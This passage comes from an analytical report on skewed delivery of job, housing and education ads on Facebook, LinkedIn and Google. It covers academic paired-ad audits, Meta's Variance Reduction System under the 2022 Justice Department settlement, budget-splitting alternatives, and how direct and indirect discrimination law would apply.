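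*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) describes paired ads as the only known way to isolate the delivery algorithm's role from outside the platform. That is broadly right, but the isolation is imperfect. Suppose two job ads each have a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.02, and the rival ad is worth 0.18 for men and 0.25 for women. If the model predicts an action rate of 0.02 for everyone for the first job ad, that ad is worth 0.22 (10 × 0.02 + 0.02) and reaches only men. If it predicts a rate of 0.03 for everyone for the second, that ad is worth 0.32 and reaches both sexes. The two audiences differ even though the model predicted the same rate for men and women for each ad. The platform's predictions still contributed to the difference, but only in combination with the higher price of reaching women.

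This possibility matters most when the gap between two ads is small. It cannot easily explain why one ad's audience is mostly male and the other's is mostly female, because a higher price for reaching women pushes both ads toward men.

### Facebook in 2019

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. In one test, they advertised bodybuilding and cosmetics to the same adults without targeting by gender. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% male on average, and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% female.

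The researchers then removed parts of each ad to see which part mattered. When the ads had only a blank image and a link to a bodybuilding or beauty site, their audiences were 48% and 40% male, respectively. Adding a headline and text changed little, but adding the picture restored nearly all of the skew. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men and women kept clicking at about the same rates as before. Facebook's software was evidently responding to the picture itself, not to a change in how people reacted to the ad.

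Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records to infer it from location. They uploaded an audience list that combined white voters from one group of media markets, such as the Raleigh area, with Black voters from another group, such as the Charlotte area. A viewer whom Facebook reported in the Raleigh area was therefore almost certainly white, and one in the Charlotte area was almost certainly Black. The researchers discarded the views that took place outside the chosen areas, which were about 10% of the total.

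People in Raleigh and Charlotte may differ in ways other than race, so the team ran each housing ad a second time with the places reversed, using Black voters from around Raleigh and white voters from around Charlotte. A difference in delivery between Black and white voters would reverse in the second run if it were due to geography, but not if it were due to race.

The job ads covered 11 occupations. The researchers ran five versions of each, four showing a person of a different race and sex and one showing nobody. All 55 ads had the same budget and eligible audience and ran at the same time. The results, as *Discrimination through optimization* reports them, included these:

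- Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white.
- Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female.
- Ads for taxi driver jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black.
- Ads for janitor jobs reached an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

Facebook's system treated the job ads differently because of what they advertised. Delivery skewed toward men for one job and toward women for another, so neither a shortage of women online nor a higher price for their attention can explain the pattern.

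Housing ads showed little skew by sex but much more by race. White users made up an estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% of the audience for cheap houses for sale. This pattern does not fit an obvious stereotype, and the researchers did not claim to know which feature of the ads caused it.

### Pictures that nobody could see

The swapped pictures suggested that Facebook's software had classified the images, but viewers' reactions might also have contributed to the skew. To rule this out, the researchers needed pictures that software could recognize but people could not.

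The researchers chose five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made a copy of each that was 98% transparent. The copies still contained the image data but looked like blank squares on a white background. (Facebook would have treated fully transparent files as duplicates.) The researchers showed the ads to themselves to confirm that users would see only white. They then ran the ten hidden pictures alongside the ten visible originals and five truly blank images, all with the same text and link.

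When the ads targeted all US adults, the audience they reached was about 58% male for ads with masculine pictures and about 44% male for ads with feminine ones. The hidden pictures produced the same skew as the visible ones. In a smaller audience, the gap was narrower, 43% male against 39%, but still too large to be chance.

Viewers couldn't have responded to a picture they couldn't see, so the skew must have begun with software that read the image file. The researchers had also set the ads' objective to "reach", which is meant to show an ad to as many people as possible rather than to find the people most likely to click.

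This is the clearest evidence that the platform's predictions can cause skew by themselves. It does not show that the predictions were wrong, since the software may have learned them from users' clicks on earlier ads.

### Jobs that require the same qualifications

A platform could defend the lumber and cashier results by saying that men and women tend to have different work experience. US law allows employers to consider qualifications, so a platform that showed job ads to qualified people might have a lawful reason for an uneven audience.

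*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this defense by pairing ads for the same kind of work at companies or in industries with different proportions of women. For example, Domino's and Instacart both need people who can drive and deliver food, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. Anyone qualified for one job would be qualified for the other, so if a platform considered only qualifications, both ads should reach the same share of women.

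The researchers ran three such pairs on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021 and repeated each on three audiences.

| Job | Share of women in each half of the pair | Facebook runs with significant skew | LinkedIn runs with significant skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's 2%, Instacart over 50% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia 19% of all staff, Netflix 35% of technical staff | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
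| Sales associate | Car dealerships 18%, jewelry stores 62% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the ad for the employer or industry with more women always reached relatively more women. Qualifications cannot explain this skew, because the software reproduced an existing difference between workforces that was unrelated to them. Differences in interest might still explain it. Perhaps more women than men wanted to drive for Instacart because they had used it or knew someone who worked there.

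The team also tested whether the advertiser's objective caused the skew. They had originally asked Facebook to find people likely to take an action such as applying. When they asked only for reach, the gap narrowed but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for every job. An employer that asks for applicants may therefore add to the skew, but Facebook's system produces some skew without that request.

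### Why LinkedIn came out differently

LinkedIn's only significant result barely passed the threshold, and the researchers said it ran in the unexpected direction. It could easily have occurred by chance, because nine tests with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each have about a 37% chance of producing at least one.

The lack of a significant skew on LinkedIn is good evidence against a very large skew but weak evidence against a small one. LinkedIn does not break down an ad's viewers by gender, so the researchers inferred sex from location, using the same voter-record method that the Facebook study had used for race. LinkedIn also hides the location of viewers in places where an ad reached only one or two people, which removed 31% to 44% of the views from one set of ads. In that set, women made up 54% of the identifiable viewers of the Instacart ad and 49% of those of the Domino's ad. The researchers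 had predicted a difference in that direction, but with fewer than 500 identifiable viewers for each ad, it would have needed to be about 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant.

The researchers did not establish why the platforms differed. LinkedIn knows its members' job titles and work history, so its predictions may depend more on experience and less on other interests. It had also built fairness measures into some of its other products, though the researchers knew of no such claim about its ads. The ads also differed, because the advertiser asked for job applicants on LinkedIn and for "conversions" on Facebook, and each company defines and predicts these in its own way. The comparison still suggests that a large platform can deliver job ads without skew as strong as Facebook's.

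### College ads

The results from 2019 and 2021 describe Meta's ad delivery before it introduced its Variance Reduction System in 2023. The system does not cover education ads, which Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested between April 2023 and April 2024 in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024).

The researchers paired for-profit colleges with public ones. In the United States, Black students make up 25% of enrollment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones, and studies have linked for-profit colleges to higher loan defaults and lower earnings. They chose colleges that admitted roughly half or more of their applicants and offered online degrees, so that a user's grades or location would matter little. The ads invited people to enroll in an online program and showed only a campus or a logo.

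In all six runs, the for-profit college's ad reached a higher share of Black users than the public college's ad, and the difference was significant in five. The skew grew when the researchers used pictures from the colleges' own ads, which more often showed Black students at the for-profit colleges and white students at the public ones. For Strayer University and Colorado State University, the skew was 7 percentage points in one earlier run and 11 with these pictures.

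The colleges' choice of pictures therefore contributed to the skew, but Meta's system produced some skew even when the ads were neutral. An advertiser would struggle to avoid that skew, because the neutral ads differed only in the college's name, its campus or logo, and the website they linked to.

The researchers also advertised three universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. In one comparison, 52% of the people who saw the ad for DeVry University were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State. Even if such a university stopped aiming its ads at Black people, Meta's software could still show them the ads disproportionately.

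These gaps are much smaller than those for lumber and cashier jobs, so other explanations deserve more weight. The combination of price and general popularity described above could explain part of a 7-point gap. Users may also respond to a familiar college name. Imana and colleagues tried to limit this effect by avoiding elite colleges and targeting people in a state unconnected to the colleges' locations, but they could not observe what each user already knew about a college.

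### Real job ads in Europe, and harmful ads

Global Witness's 2021 ad test in the United Kingdom was simpler than the academic audits but found a similar skew. Nearly all the people shown the mechanic job ad were men and nearly all those shown the nursery nurse ad were women, so here too a higher price for reaching women cannot be the whole explanation. Later tests in France and the Netherlands make it unlikely that the British result was due to chance or to something specific to the United Kingdom. Imana and colleagues note that AlgorithmWatch's ads in five countries also extended the finding to European users. AlgorithmWatch's test also included Google.

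Global Witness did not compare jobs that require the same qualifications. Mechanics and nursery nurses need different training, so a platform could argue that its software had found the people able to do each job. The Domino's and Instacart comparison counters that argument for Facebook's US system in 2021, but nobody has shown how much of the British skew comes from differences in qualifications.

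In a 2023 study, Ali and co-authors collected more than 32,000 ads from 132 Facebook users over three months and identified those that people found problematic, such as scams and clickbait. Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to see them. Advertisers probably caused some of this disparity, since a scammer may target older people on purpose. But 22% of the problematic ads had no specific targeting, which suggests that Facebook's delivery system contributed. Because the study observed real ads instead of running matched pairs, it could not separate the effects of the platform's predictions from those of competition or users' own habits.

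### What outside auditors cannot see

All of these experiments use a small, deliberately chosen set of ads. Auditors pick pairs they expect to show skew, because that is the most efficient way to find out whether skew is possible. The 90% male audience for lumber jobs is therefore weak evidence about the average job ad. Auditing every kind of ad would be expensive, since the three job pairs on Facebook and LinkedIn cost nearly $5,000 and took months to prepare.

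Auditors also often lack data on race, because few US states publish voter records that include it. This is why so much of the evidence comes from North Carolina. Elsewhere, auditors can estimate race from a person's surname and address, but the estimates are often wrong, and Imana and colleagues show that these errors make skew look smaller than it is. Suppose the labels are right 80% of the time for both Black and white users, and one ad's audience is 60% Black while another's is 50%. The auditor would count 56% and 50%, because some Black viewers are labeled white and some white viewers are labeled Black. The measured gap would be 6 points instead of 10, and an audit would need nearly three times as many viewers to detect it with the same confidence.

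The researchers propose correcting for the labels' known error rate, and in simulations their method found skew that an ordinary audit had missed. They used simulated ads because nobody outside the platform knows the true skew of real ones. The correction could make audits possible in many more places, but it requires knowing how often the labels are wrong for the people in the audit.

Uploaded lists can also mislead auditors, because a platform can show an ad only to the people it can match to an account, and it matches some groups more often than others. In a 2025 audit of Meta, Imana and colleagues uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. After matching, the audiences were about 57% white and 55% female. An auditor who ran a single ad and compared its viewers with the original list would have mistaken this imbalance for delivery skew. A paired comparison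 avoids the mistake because both ads start from the same matched audience.

Most of the evidence also concerns Facebook and Meta, partly because Facebook reports the sex of an ad's viewers and LinkedIn does not. The recent evidence on Google is suggestive but less conclusive about cause, because the state agency's Google Search ads, which skewed toward men, were a working campaign and not a paired test. Other platforms may not behave as Facebook did, but a lack of audits does not show that their delivery is free of skew.

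### What is settled, and what Meta's records could show

On Facebook, both the platform's predictions and advertisers' competition for users who are expensive to reach cause skew. Differences in qualifications do not explain the skew for the three pairs of jobs tested in 2021.

Nobody outside the platforms knows how much each cause contributes to the skew of a typical job ad, or whether the predictions are accurate. Meta could answer much of the first question from its auction records. For each user who was eligible to see an ad for a mechanic job, it could look up the bid, the estimated action rate, the quality score and the value of the ad that won. It could then simulate the same auctions with the average action rate set equal for men and women. If the audience went from 96% male to 60% male, the predictions would account for most of the skew. Meta could measure the effect of competition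 by simulating the auctions with rival ads worth the same for both sexes. The two effects might not sum to the total skew, because a low prediction hurts an ad's chance of winning more when the rival's bid is high.

Existing records are not enough to check whether the model's predictions are accurate, because the women who saw a mechanic's ad were mostly those the model had predicted would click. Showing the ad to a random sample of users would test the predictions, and also whether men are more likely to click. If the model predicted that 1% of the women would click and 2% did, it underestimated their click rate, and that error caused some of the skew.

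Even an accurate prediction might partly reflect the platform's own past ad delivery. If women have seldom seen ads for garage work, they have had few chances to click on them or become interested in the job. The audits lasted hours or days, so they could not measure this effect. Meta could test for it by showing some women more of these ads over several months and checking whether their response changed.

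## Whether the skew can be corrected, and who pays

Meta can change who sees an ad without knowing how much of the skew comes from its predictions and how much from competition. In 2019 it hid sex, age and other traits from the software that builds lookalike audiences, but this made little difference. In 2023 it began to measure the audiences of some ads and adjust their bids. This reduced the skew much more, but advertisers paid more for each person they reached.

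### Hiding protected traits from the software

In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and brokers exclude protected groups from housing ads. Facebook settled a year later. Galen Sherwin, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, called the settlement "a huge deal" (Fortune, 2019). Among other changes, Facebook agreed that its lookalike tool would ignore eight profile fields, including age, gender, religious views and ZIP code, for housing, job and credit ads. The tool could still consider country, region, profession and field of study. Facebook named the new version Special Ad Audiences.

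Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether Facebook's new Special Ad Audiences were more balanced than its older lookalike audiences. They compiled lists of 10,000 New York voters with known shares of men and women, and had Facebook build both kinds of audience from each list. They showed both audiences the same plain ad for Google's search engine. When everyone on the list was a woman, women made up 96.1% of the viewers in the lookalike audience and 91.2% in the Special Ad Audience. When everyone was a man, men made up over 99% and over 95%. The age skew also hardly changed. From a list of voters aged 18 to 24, both tools produced an audience with an average age of about 22.

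Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers used its estimates of audience size to work out how many voters of known race each audience contained. A Special Ad Audience built from Black voters in North Carolina included about 62% of the Black voters on a larger list but only 12% of the white voters on another. For the lookalike audience, the figures were 61% and 16%. Most people in these audiences were on neither list, so this result is only suggestive.

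The researchers also simulated an employer seeking recruits similar to its current staff, using Facebook as the employer. They generated every email address with two to five letters before "@fb.com", more than 12 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. They built a Special Ad Audience from those accounts and showed it a general job ad. Men made up 88% of the viewers, and men aged 25 to 34 alone made up 48%. When the audience was built from random phone numbers instead, men made up 54%. An employer might have chosen this tool to avoid discriminating.

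Proxies explain why removing the gender field achieved so little. Suppose that five online habits are each twice as common among women as among men, and that within each sex the habits are unrelated. No single habit identifies women reliably, but if there are equal numbers of men and women, women outnumber men by 32 to 1 among people who have all five (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). Facebook's software could draw on far more than five habits. It also searched for whatever the people on a list had in common, and when everyone on the list is a woman, much of that correlates with being a woman.

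Even a perfectly balanced audience tool would not have fixed the skew in ad delivery. Sapiezynski and colleagues advertised different jobs to a single Special Ad Audience that they expected to be roughly balanced by sex. Women made up 72% of the people who saw an ad for supermarket jobs, and men 66% of those who saw an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence.

The researchers did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement, since the company had promised only to remove certain fields and had apparently done so. The settlement was partly at fault, because it specified what information the software could use but set no standard for the audience it produced. But once the study appeared in December 2019, Facebook had good reason to doubt that the tool worked, and the company kept offering it until 2022.

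### The 2022 settlement

The US housing department filed its own complaint against Facebook in August 2018. The Justice Department took the case to court in June 2022, and Meta settled immediately. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054. The penalty was trivial for Meta, though it was the legal maximum according to the Justice Department's summary of the case.

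The important terms required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a system that would bring each ad's actual audience closer to its eligible audience. The two sides had until December 2022 to agree on numerical targets. The settlement would last four years if they agreed; otherwise it would lapse at the end of 2022 and the government could resume litigation. They agreed, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced the targets in January 2023.

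The settlement covers only housing ads, but Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would also extend the new Variance Reduction System (VRS) to US job and credit ads. By then Meta no longer considered it enough to remove targeting options. When it introduced VRS, Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reach different groups even when advertisers cannot target by gender, age or ZIP code.

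### How the Variance Reduction System works

VRS starts once an advertiser has declared that an ad is for housing, a job or credit, and the ad is running. Imana and colleagues describe a cycle that repeats throughout the campaign:

1. Calculate each group's eligible ratio, which is its share of all the ad views that the eligible audience received on Meta in the past 30 days.
2. Calculate each group's delivery ratio, which is its share of the views of this particular ad so far.
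3. Combine the differences into a single number, the variance.
4. Raise or lower the ad's bid for the next users, so that the delivery ratios move toward the eligible ratios.

The formula for the variance is:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of an ad's views went to men and 60% to women. Each group is 0.1 away from its eligible ratio, so the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. This is the share of views that would have to move from one group to the other to match the eligible ratios. For an ad with 1,000 views, 100 would have to move from women to men. If 96% of the views went to men, as with the ad for mechanics in Britain, the variance would be 46%.

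The eligible ratio counts views because some people use Facebook far more than others. If an eligible audience consists of 100 men who each saw 300 ads last month and 100 women who each saw 100, the eligible ratio for men is 75%, although half the people are women. VRS would then treat an ad with 75% of its views from men as perfectly balanced.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and leaves out those whose sex it does not know. It estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, and assigns a user to the most likely of four groups (Black, Hispanic, white or other) if the probability for that group is at least 50%. Meta also adds random noise to its counts so that nobody can work out one person's estimated race from them.

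The software that adjusts the bids receives the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. It has learned from past data whether raising or lowering the bid for such a user tends to reduce the variance. The summary is presumably useful because it correlates with sex and race. If so, VRS relies on the same kind of proxies that defeated Special Ad Audiences, but uses them to even out an audience.

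In the earlier auction example, the job ad had a bid of 10, a quality score of 0.02, and an estimated action rate of 0.02 for men and 0.01 for women. It beat the rival ad, worth 0.18, only when the user was a man. If VRS multiplies the bid for women by m, the ad reaches them when:

10 × m × 0.01 + 0.02 > 0.18

So m must be more than 1.6. At 1.7, the ad is worth 0.19 and women see it. VRS can also even out an audience by lowering the bid for men. With a multiplier below 0.8, the ad would be worth less than 0.18 for men and would lose to the rival.

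The higher bid for women means the employer pays more for their clicks. Suppose the platform charges for each click at the lowest bid that would have won the auction. A click from a man then costs 8 and a click from a woman costs 16, because the model expects women to click half as often. The employer still pays the same for each view.

The settlement requires only a set share of Meta's housing ads to meet each variance threshold, and it excludes ads with fewer than 300 views.

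| Variance threshold | Ads with 300 or more views | Ads with 1,000 or more views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The ad with a 40/60 split would just meet the 10% threshold. The targets for race are lower than those for sex, so Meta may leave nearly one in five housing ads with a racial variance above 10%.

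### An outside test of VRS

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of VRS on real ads. They switched VRS on by declaring an ad as housing and left it off by not declaring it. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They ran each ad with and without VRS for 24 hours on a $20 budget, using separate audiences with the same demographic make-up so that the two copies would not bid against each other. Six ads, tested for both sex and race on three audiences, made 36 paired experiments.

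In all 18 experiments on race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, VRS brought it below 5%. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average results of the ads that ran with VRS. This is partly circular, because ads tend to be close to their own average. But the estimate of 42% Black and 58% white was also close to the make-up of the accounts Meta had matched to the researchers' lists, which supports it.

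The experiments on sex are less informative. In 15 of the 18, the variance was already below 5% without VRS, so there was little to correct. The test therefore does not show whether VRS could even out an audience as lopsided as the one for the mechanic's ad.

Across all 36 pairs, the VRS correction reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. An employer whose budget would otherwise reach 10,000 people would reach about 9,000. In the auction example, the cost of a view stayed the same because there was only one rival. Real rivals vary in value, and an ad that has to win more often among one group must beat some of the more expensive ones, which may be part of the reason the cost rose.

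Meta does not tell advertisers how VRS has changed their bids or what the changes cost them. An employer might notice that a campaign had become more expensive without learning why.

VRS had much less effect when the researchers declared the hair product ad as a job or credit ad than as a housing ad. Black users received 60% to 65% of the views without VRS, 43% to 44% under the housing declaration, and 55% to 60% under the job and credit declarations. The variance for jobs and credit therefore stayed above 10%. Meta has no legal targets for these two categories and may have chosen looser ones. The evidence comes from one ad on three audiences, and the ad was not for a job. Still, Meta had said it would apply the same system to all three categories, and it has not published its targets for jobs and credit.

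### What the targets allow

Imana and colleagues also object to the settlement's definition of success, which counts views rather than people reached. Suppose an ad's eligible ratio is 50% for each sex. If 100 men each see the ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero. Nobody has shown that Meta produces results this extreme, but a regulator that cares about access to housing should at least measure how many different people in each group saw the ad.

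The targets also count an ad with a thousand views as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet them by correcting small campaigns and leaving large ones alone. To gauge the possible effect, the researchers looked at nearly 33,000 US political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and views. The largest 19% received 78.9% of views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while nearly four fifths of views came from ads it had not corrected. The researchers do not claim that Meta does this, and they could not have detected it with their own $20 ads. They recommend separate targets for small and large ads to remove the doubt.

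Their most serious objection is that the settlement permits "leveling down", making a result more equal by taking from the better-off group without helping the other. Suppose an ad reaches 300 men and 100 women, from an audience in which each sex accounts for half of all ad views. If Meta lowers its bids until the ad reaches 90 men and 90 women, the variance disappears, but fewer women see the ad than before. Something similar happened to the hair product ad in the test, where the number of people reached fell in both groups in four of six comparisons.

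Leveling down sometimes helps. If a garage has one vacancy, a woman who sees the ad has a better chance of getting the job when fewer men apply. But leveling down does nothing for a woman who does not see the ad, and it has no such benefit when the ad offers something people don't compete for, such as information about a public service. Imana and colleagues suggest a rule that the total number of views must not fall when Meta applies VRS. Meta would then have to even out an audience by adding views for the group that had received too few.

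The settlement's checks would not have revealed most of these problems. Meta paid the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, although the Justice Department had to consent to its appointment. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from figures Meta supplied and compared the results with the targets. According to Imana and colleagues, it ran no test ads and received no information about costs. Meta reported in 2023 that Guidehouse had confirmed that VRS met the agreed standards, and the firm had issued five reports by the end of 2024. These reports are reasonable evidence that Meta's figures met the targets, but they do not show whether more people saw housing ads.

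### Splitting the budget

An advertiser can also correct skew by dividing its budget among groups and running a separate campaign for each. In an ordinary campaign, the platform's software can spend most of the money on whichever group is cheapest to reach. With separate budgets, the money set aside for women can only go toward reaching women.

Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences. Suppose it costs $4 to show an ad to a thousand men and $5 to show it to a thousand women. If an employer spends $50 on each group, it gets 12,500 views from men and 10,000 from women, so 56% of the views go to men. To get equal numbers from the same $100, it has to spend about $44 on men and $56 on women, which buys roughly 11,100 views from each. These prices change over time, so someone has to keep adjusting the budgets.

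Imana and colleagues compared a single $20 campaign using VRS with four $5 campaigns aimed separately at white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people than VRS did, and at a lower cost per person, whether they counted Black, white, male or female users. Some of the extra cost of VRS therefore comes from Meta's design and is not necessary for fairness.

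But employers and landlords cannot easily copy this method. In the United States, Meta bars them from targeting by sex, and few advertisers know the race of the people they want to reach. The researchers suggest that Meta could split the budget for them, since it already has tools that divide an advertiser's money among campaigns. For race, however, Meta would have to assign each user to an estimated racial group and use that to decide which campaign could reach them. VRS avoids this by using estimated race only in totals, so budget splitting, though it might be cheaper, would intrude more on users' privacy.

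### A government campaign on Google

Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting in the real campaign that a US state agency ran on Google Search to advertise help for small businesses. The agency ran one campaign to get clicks and another to get "conversions", which it defined as further clicks on useful links on its website. Between April and November 2024, men received 55.0% of the views in the click campaign and 48.6% in the conversion campaign, excluding users whose gender Google did not know.

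On Google, an advertiser can reach users of unknown gender by excluding only men or only women. In January and February 2025, the researchers therefore ran separate campaigns for men and women and alternated which one also included users of unknown gender. Half the budget went to each sex.

| Men's share of views, leaving out users of unknown gender | Ordinary campaign | Campaigns that included unknown users | Campaigns for one gender only |
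|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking clicks | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Seeking conversions | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

In the click campaign, targeting one gender at a time clearly reduced the skew, although men still received more of the views because women cost more to reach. Including unknown users made almost no difference. The 99% confidence interval for that result was 53.3% to 56.1%, so the true change may have been zero. Corpus and Koenecke estimate that, at the scale of the original campaign, including unknown users would have reached about 400 more women, and targeting one gender at a time over 4,000 more.

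The results were different for the conversion campaign, which had been close to even from the start. Including unknown users brought it slightly closer to an even split, but targeting one gender at a time pushed it too far toward men. The trial lasted only six weeks and took place at a different time of year from the original campaigns, so something other than the method may have caused some of these changes.

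Targeting one gender at a time cost the most. Including users of unknown gender cost less, but still more than ignoring gender. This is consistent with the finding that budget splitting was cheaper than VRS on Meta, because the agency compared budget splitting with making no correction.

The agency also had to find the skew before it could address it. An outside marketing firm held the campaign data and shared it only on request, through a slow and difficult process. An agency with less determined staff, or without researchers to help, might never have noticed the problem. Google could reduce this burden with a tool that measures and explains skew, as Corpus and Koenecke recommend. They also point out that Google's advertising grants to nonprofits limit the price of a click to $2. This seemingly neutral limit could keep a charity from reaching women if their clicks cost more.

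### Letting users decide

VRS and budget splitting both try to equalize the audience without asking users what they want to see. Ebadolahi's (2025) report for Upturn, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends that platforms ask people for their preferences on ads about economic opportunities and act on the answers, instead of relying on the platforms' own judgments of relevance. A woman who says she wants to hear about garage work would then see the ad even if her past clicks suggested she wasn't interested. This answers Meta's objection that equal audiences ignore real differences in interest, but it helps only people who state a preference, so it would do little for a woman who had never considered becoming a mechanic.

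Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off relevance predictions for job, housing and credit ads. This would remove one cause of skew but not the effect of competition, and it could make delivery equal by keeping an ad from both men and women. In the auction example, suppose the platform replaced the separate predictions for men and women with their average, 0.015. The job ad would be worth 10 × 0.015 + 0.02 = 0.17 for everyone and would always lose to the rival. The employer would have to raise its bid from 10 to about 10.7 to reach anyone. Reaching both sexes might justify this small increase, but somebody would still have to pay it.

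### What happened after June 2026

The court's oversight of Meta most likely ended as scheduled on June 27, 2026, four years after the settlement took effect. The settlement did not renew automatically. Meta and the Justice Department could have asked the court to change the terms, but neither appears to have announced an extension.

It is not publicly known whether Meta still runs VRS. Meta's other restrictions on these ads remained in place that summer, but they cover targeting, and Meta could keep them all while switching VRS off. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, compared the June 28 and August 1 versions of Meta's help page on these ads and found only minor changes in wording. The page still listed age, gender, ZIP code and lookalike audiences among the options that Meta limits or withholds. On July 9, ConductAtlas also recorded that US advertisers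 still had to declare housing, job and financial ads.

Meta has some reasons to keep VRS. It has already built the system, and the Justice Department could bring a new case if housing ads became skewed again, because its promise not to sue over the same allegations ended with the settlement. But VRS makes ads more expensive for Meta's customers, and Meta no longer has to report its results to a reviewer. Outsiders could find out whether Meta has kept VRS by repeating the paired experiments, which would cost $1,440 for all 36 pairs at $20 per ad.

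### What the ability to correct skew implies

Since 2023, Meta has been able to use VRS to change the make-up of an ad's audience while the ad is running, which makes it hard for the company to argue that it cannot control that make-up. Andreas Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap depends on a lack of control, which no longer exists for racial skew in US housing ads.

This does not prove that Meta could have corrected the skew in 2019, when researchers first published evidence of it. Meta says that VRS took more than a year of work with the government. But Meta could have started that work in 2019. It had the published evidence, and other researchers had already designed an auction that limited skew, so it had much less excuse for waiting until the government sued.

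The same reasoning applies to ads that VRS does not cover. Meta introduced the system for the United States, so it would not have corrected the mechanic's ad in Britain. Estimating race from surnames and ZIP codes may not work well in other countries, but Meta takes sex from users' profiles, which it has everywhere. It would need to show why correcting for sex is practical in Ohio but not in France or the Netherlands. Similarly, if VRS does less for job ads than for housing ads, Meta would struggle to attribute the difference to technical limits.

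Advertisers gained some responsibility too. Corpus and Koenecke note that US advertisers can label other campaigns as belonging to a special category to have VRS adjust the delivery. In Imana and colleagues' test, this worked for ads for two universities. A college that knows its ads reach too few members of one group can therefore try this label, although it would pay more and lose some targeting options.

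Under Meta's design for VRS, advertisers pay more to correct skew, and some users miss ads they would otherwise have seen. An employer that asked to reach all adults can fairly object to paying more, since it did not choose the auction and cannot see how VRS changes its bids. Meta could answer that other advertisers raise the price of reaching women, and that it gives up their payments whenever it shows a job ad instead. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta share the cost by changing how it calculates prices for these ads. Meta could, for example, use the higher bid to decide who wins the auction but charge the employer the ordinary price.

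Meta has the stronger duty to pay for correcting the skew that its own predictions cause, especially where they underestimate women's interest. Where the skew comes from competition or real differences in interest, there is a better case for sharing the cost with advertisers, or for public funding when a government wants an even audience for ads about its own services. Nobody outside Meta can currently say how much of the skew comes from each source. Until Meta publishes the evidence, it is reasonable for it to bear most of the cost, because it controls the auction and holds the records that could justify a different division.

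If Meta has switched VRS off since June 2026, it cannot describe any skew that returned as an unforeseen result of machine learning. People at the company would have made that decision, and they could have predicted its effect from three years of their own measurements.

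## Whether liability requires intent

Even if people at Meta could predict that switching off VRS would make some audiences uneven again, US law does not equate predicting a result with intending it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a woman challenged a state law that gave veterans, nearly all of them men, priority for government jobs. The Supreme Court upheld the law because legislators had passed it despite its effect on women, not because of it. The case concerned the Constitution, but courts have also used its definition of intent when applying civil rights statutes. A claim against a platform that notices a skew and does not correct it may therefore depend on whether the law also forbids unintentional discrimination.

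### Direct and indirect discrimination

Suppose a garage advertises a mechanic's job to all adults, and the platform's model uses each user's sex as an input. Women have clicked less often on such ads, so the model gives a woman a lower estimated action rate than a man with the same interests. This looks like direct discrimination (disparate treatment in the US), because a user's sex changes how the software treats them. Now suppose the model doesn't use sex as an input but gives higher rates to people who follow car repair pages, most of whom are men. Women might see the ad just as rarely, but the natural claim would be indirect discrimination (disparate impact), because the software applies the same neutral-looking rule to everyone.

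Direct discrimination does not require hostility. The Los Angeles water department made female employees pay more into its pension fund than male employees because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Manhart* (1978) that the department had discriminated, since many women do not outlive the average man. A platform that fed users' sex into its model would face the same objection if it defended its predictions as accurate.

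British courts give motive even less weight. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a public pool let people in free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr. James had to pay and his wife did not, though both were 61. The council had only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination because Mr. James would have got in free if he had been a woman.

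A woman who claims direct discrimination has to show that she was treated worse because of her sex, and outsiders can seldom see what goes into an ad model. If the model uses proxies, sex may not be among its inputs. Indirect discrimination is the more useful claim when nobody chose the segment, because it starts from the result and she does not need to identify anyone who decided to exclude women.

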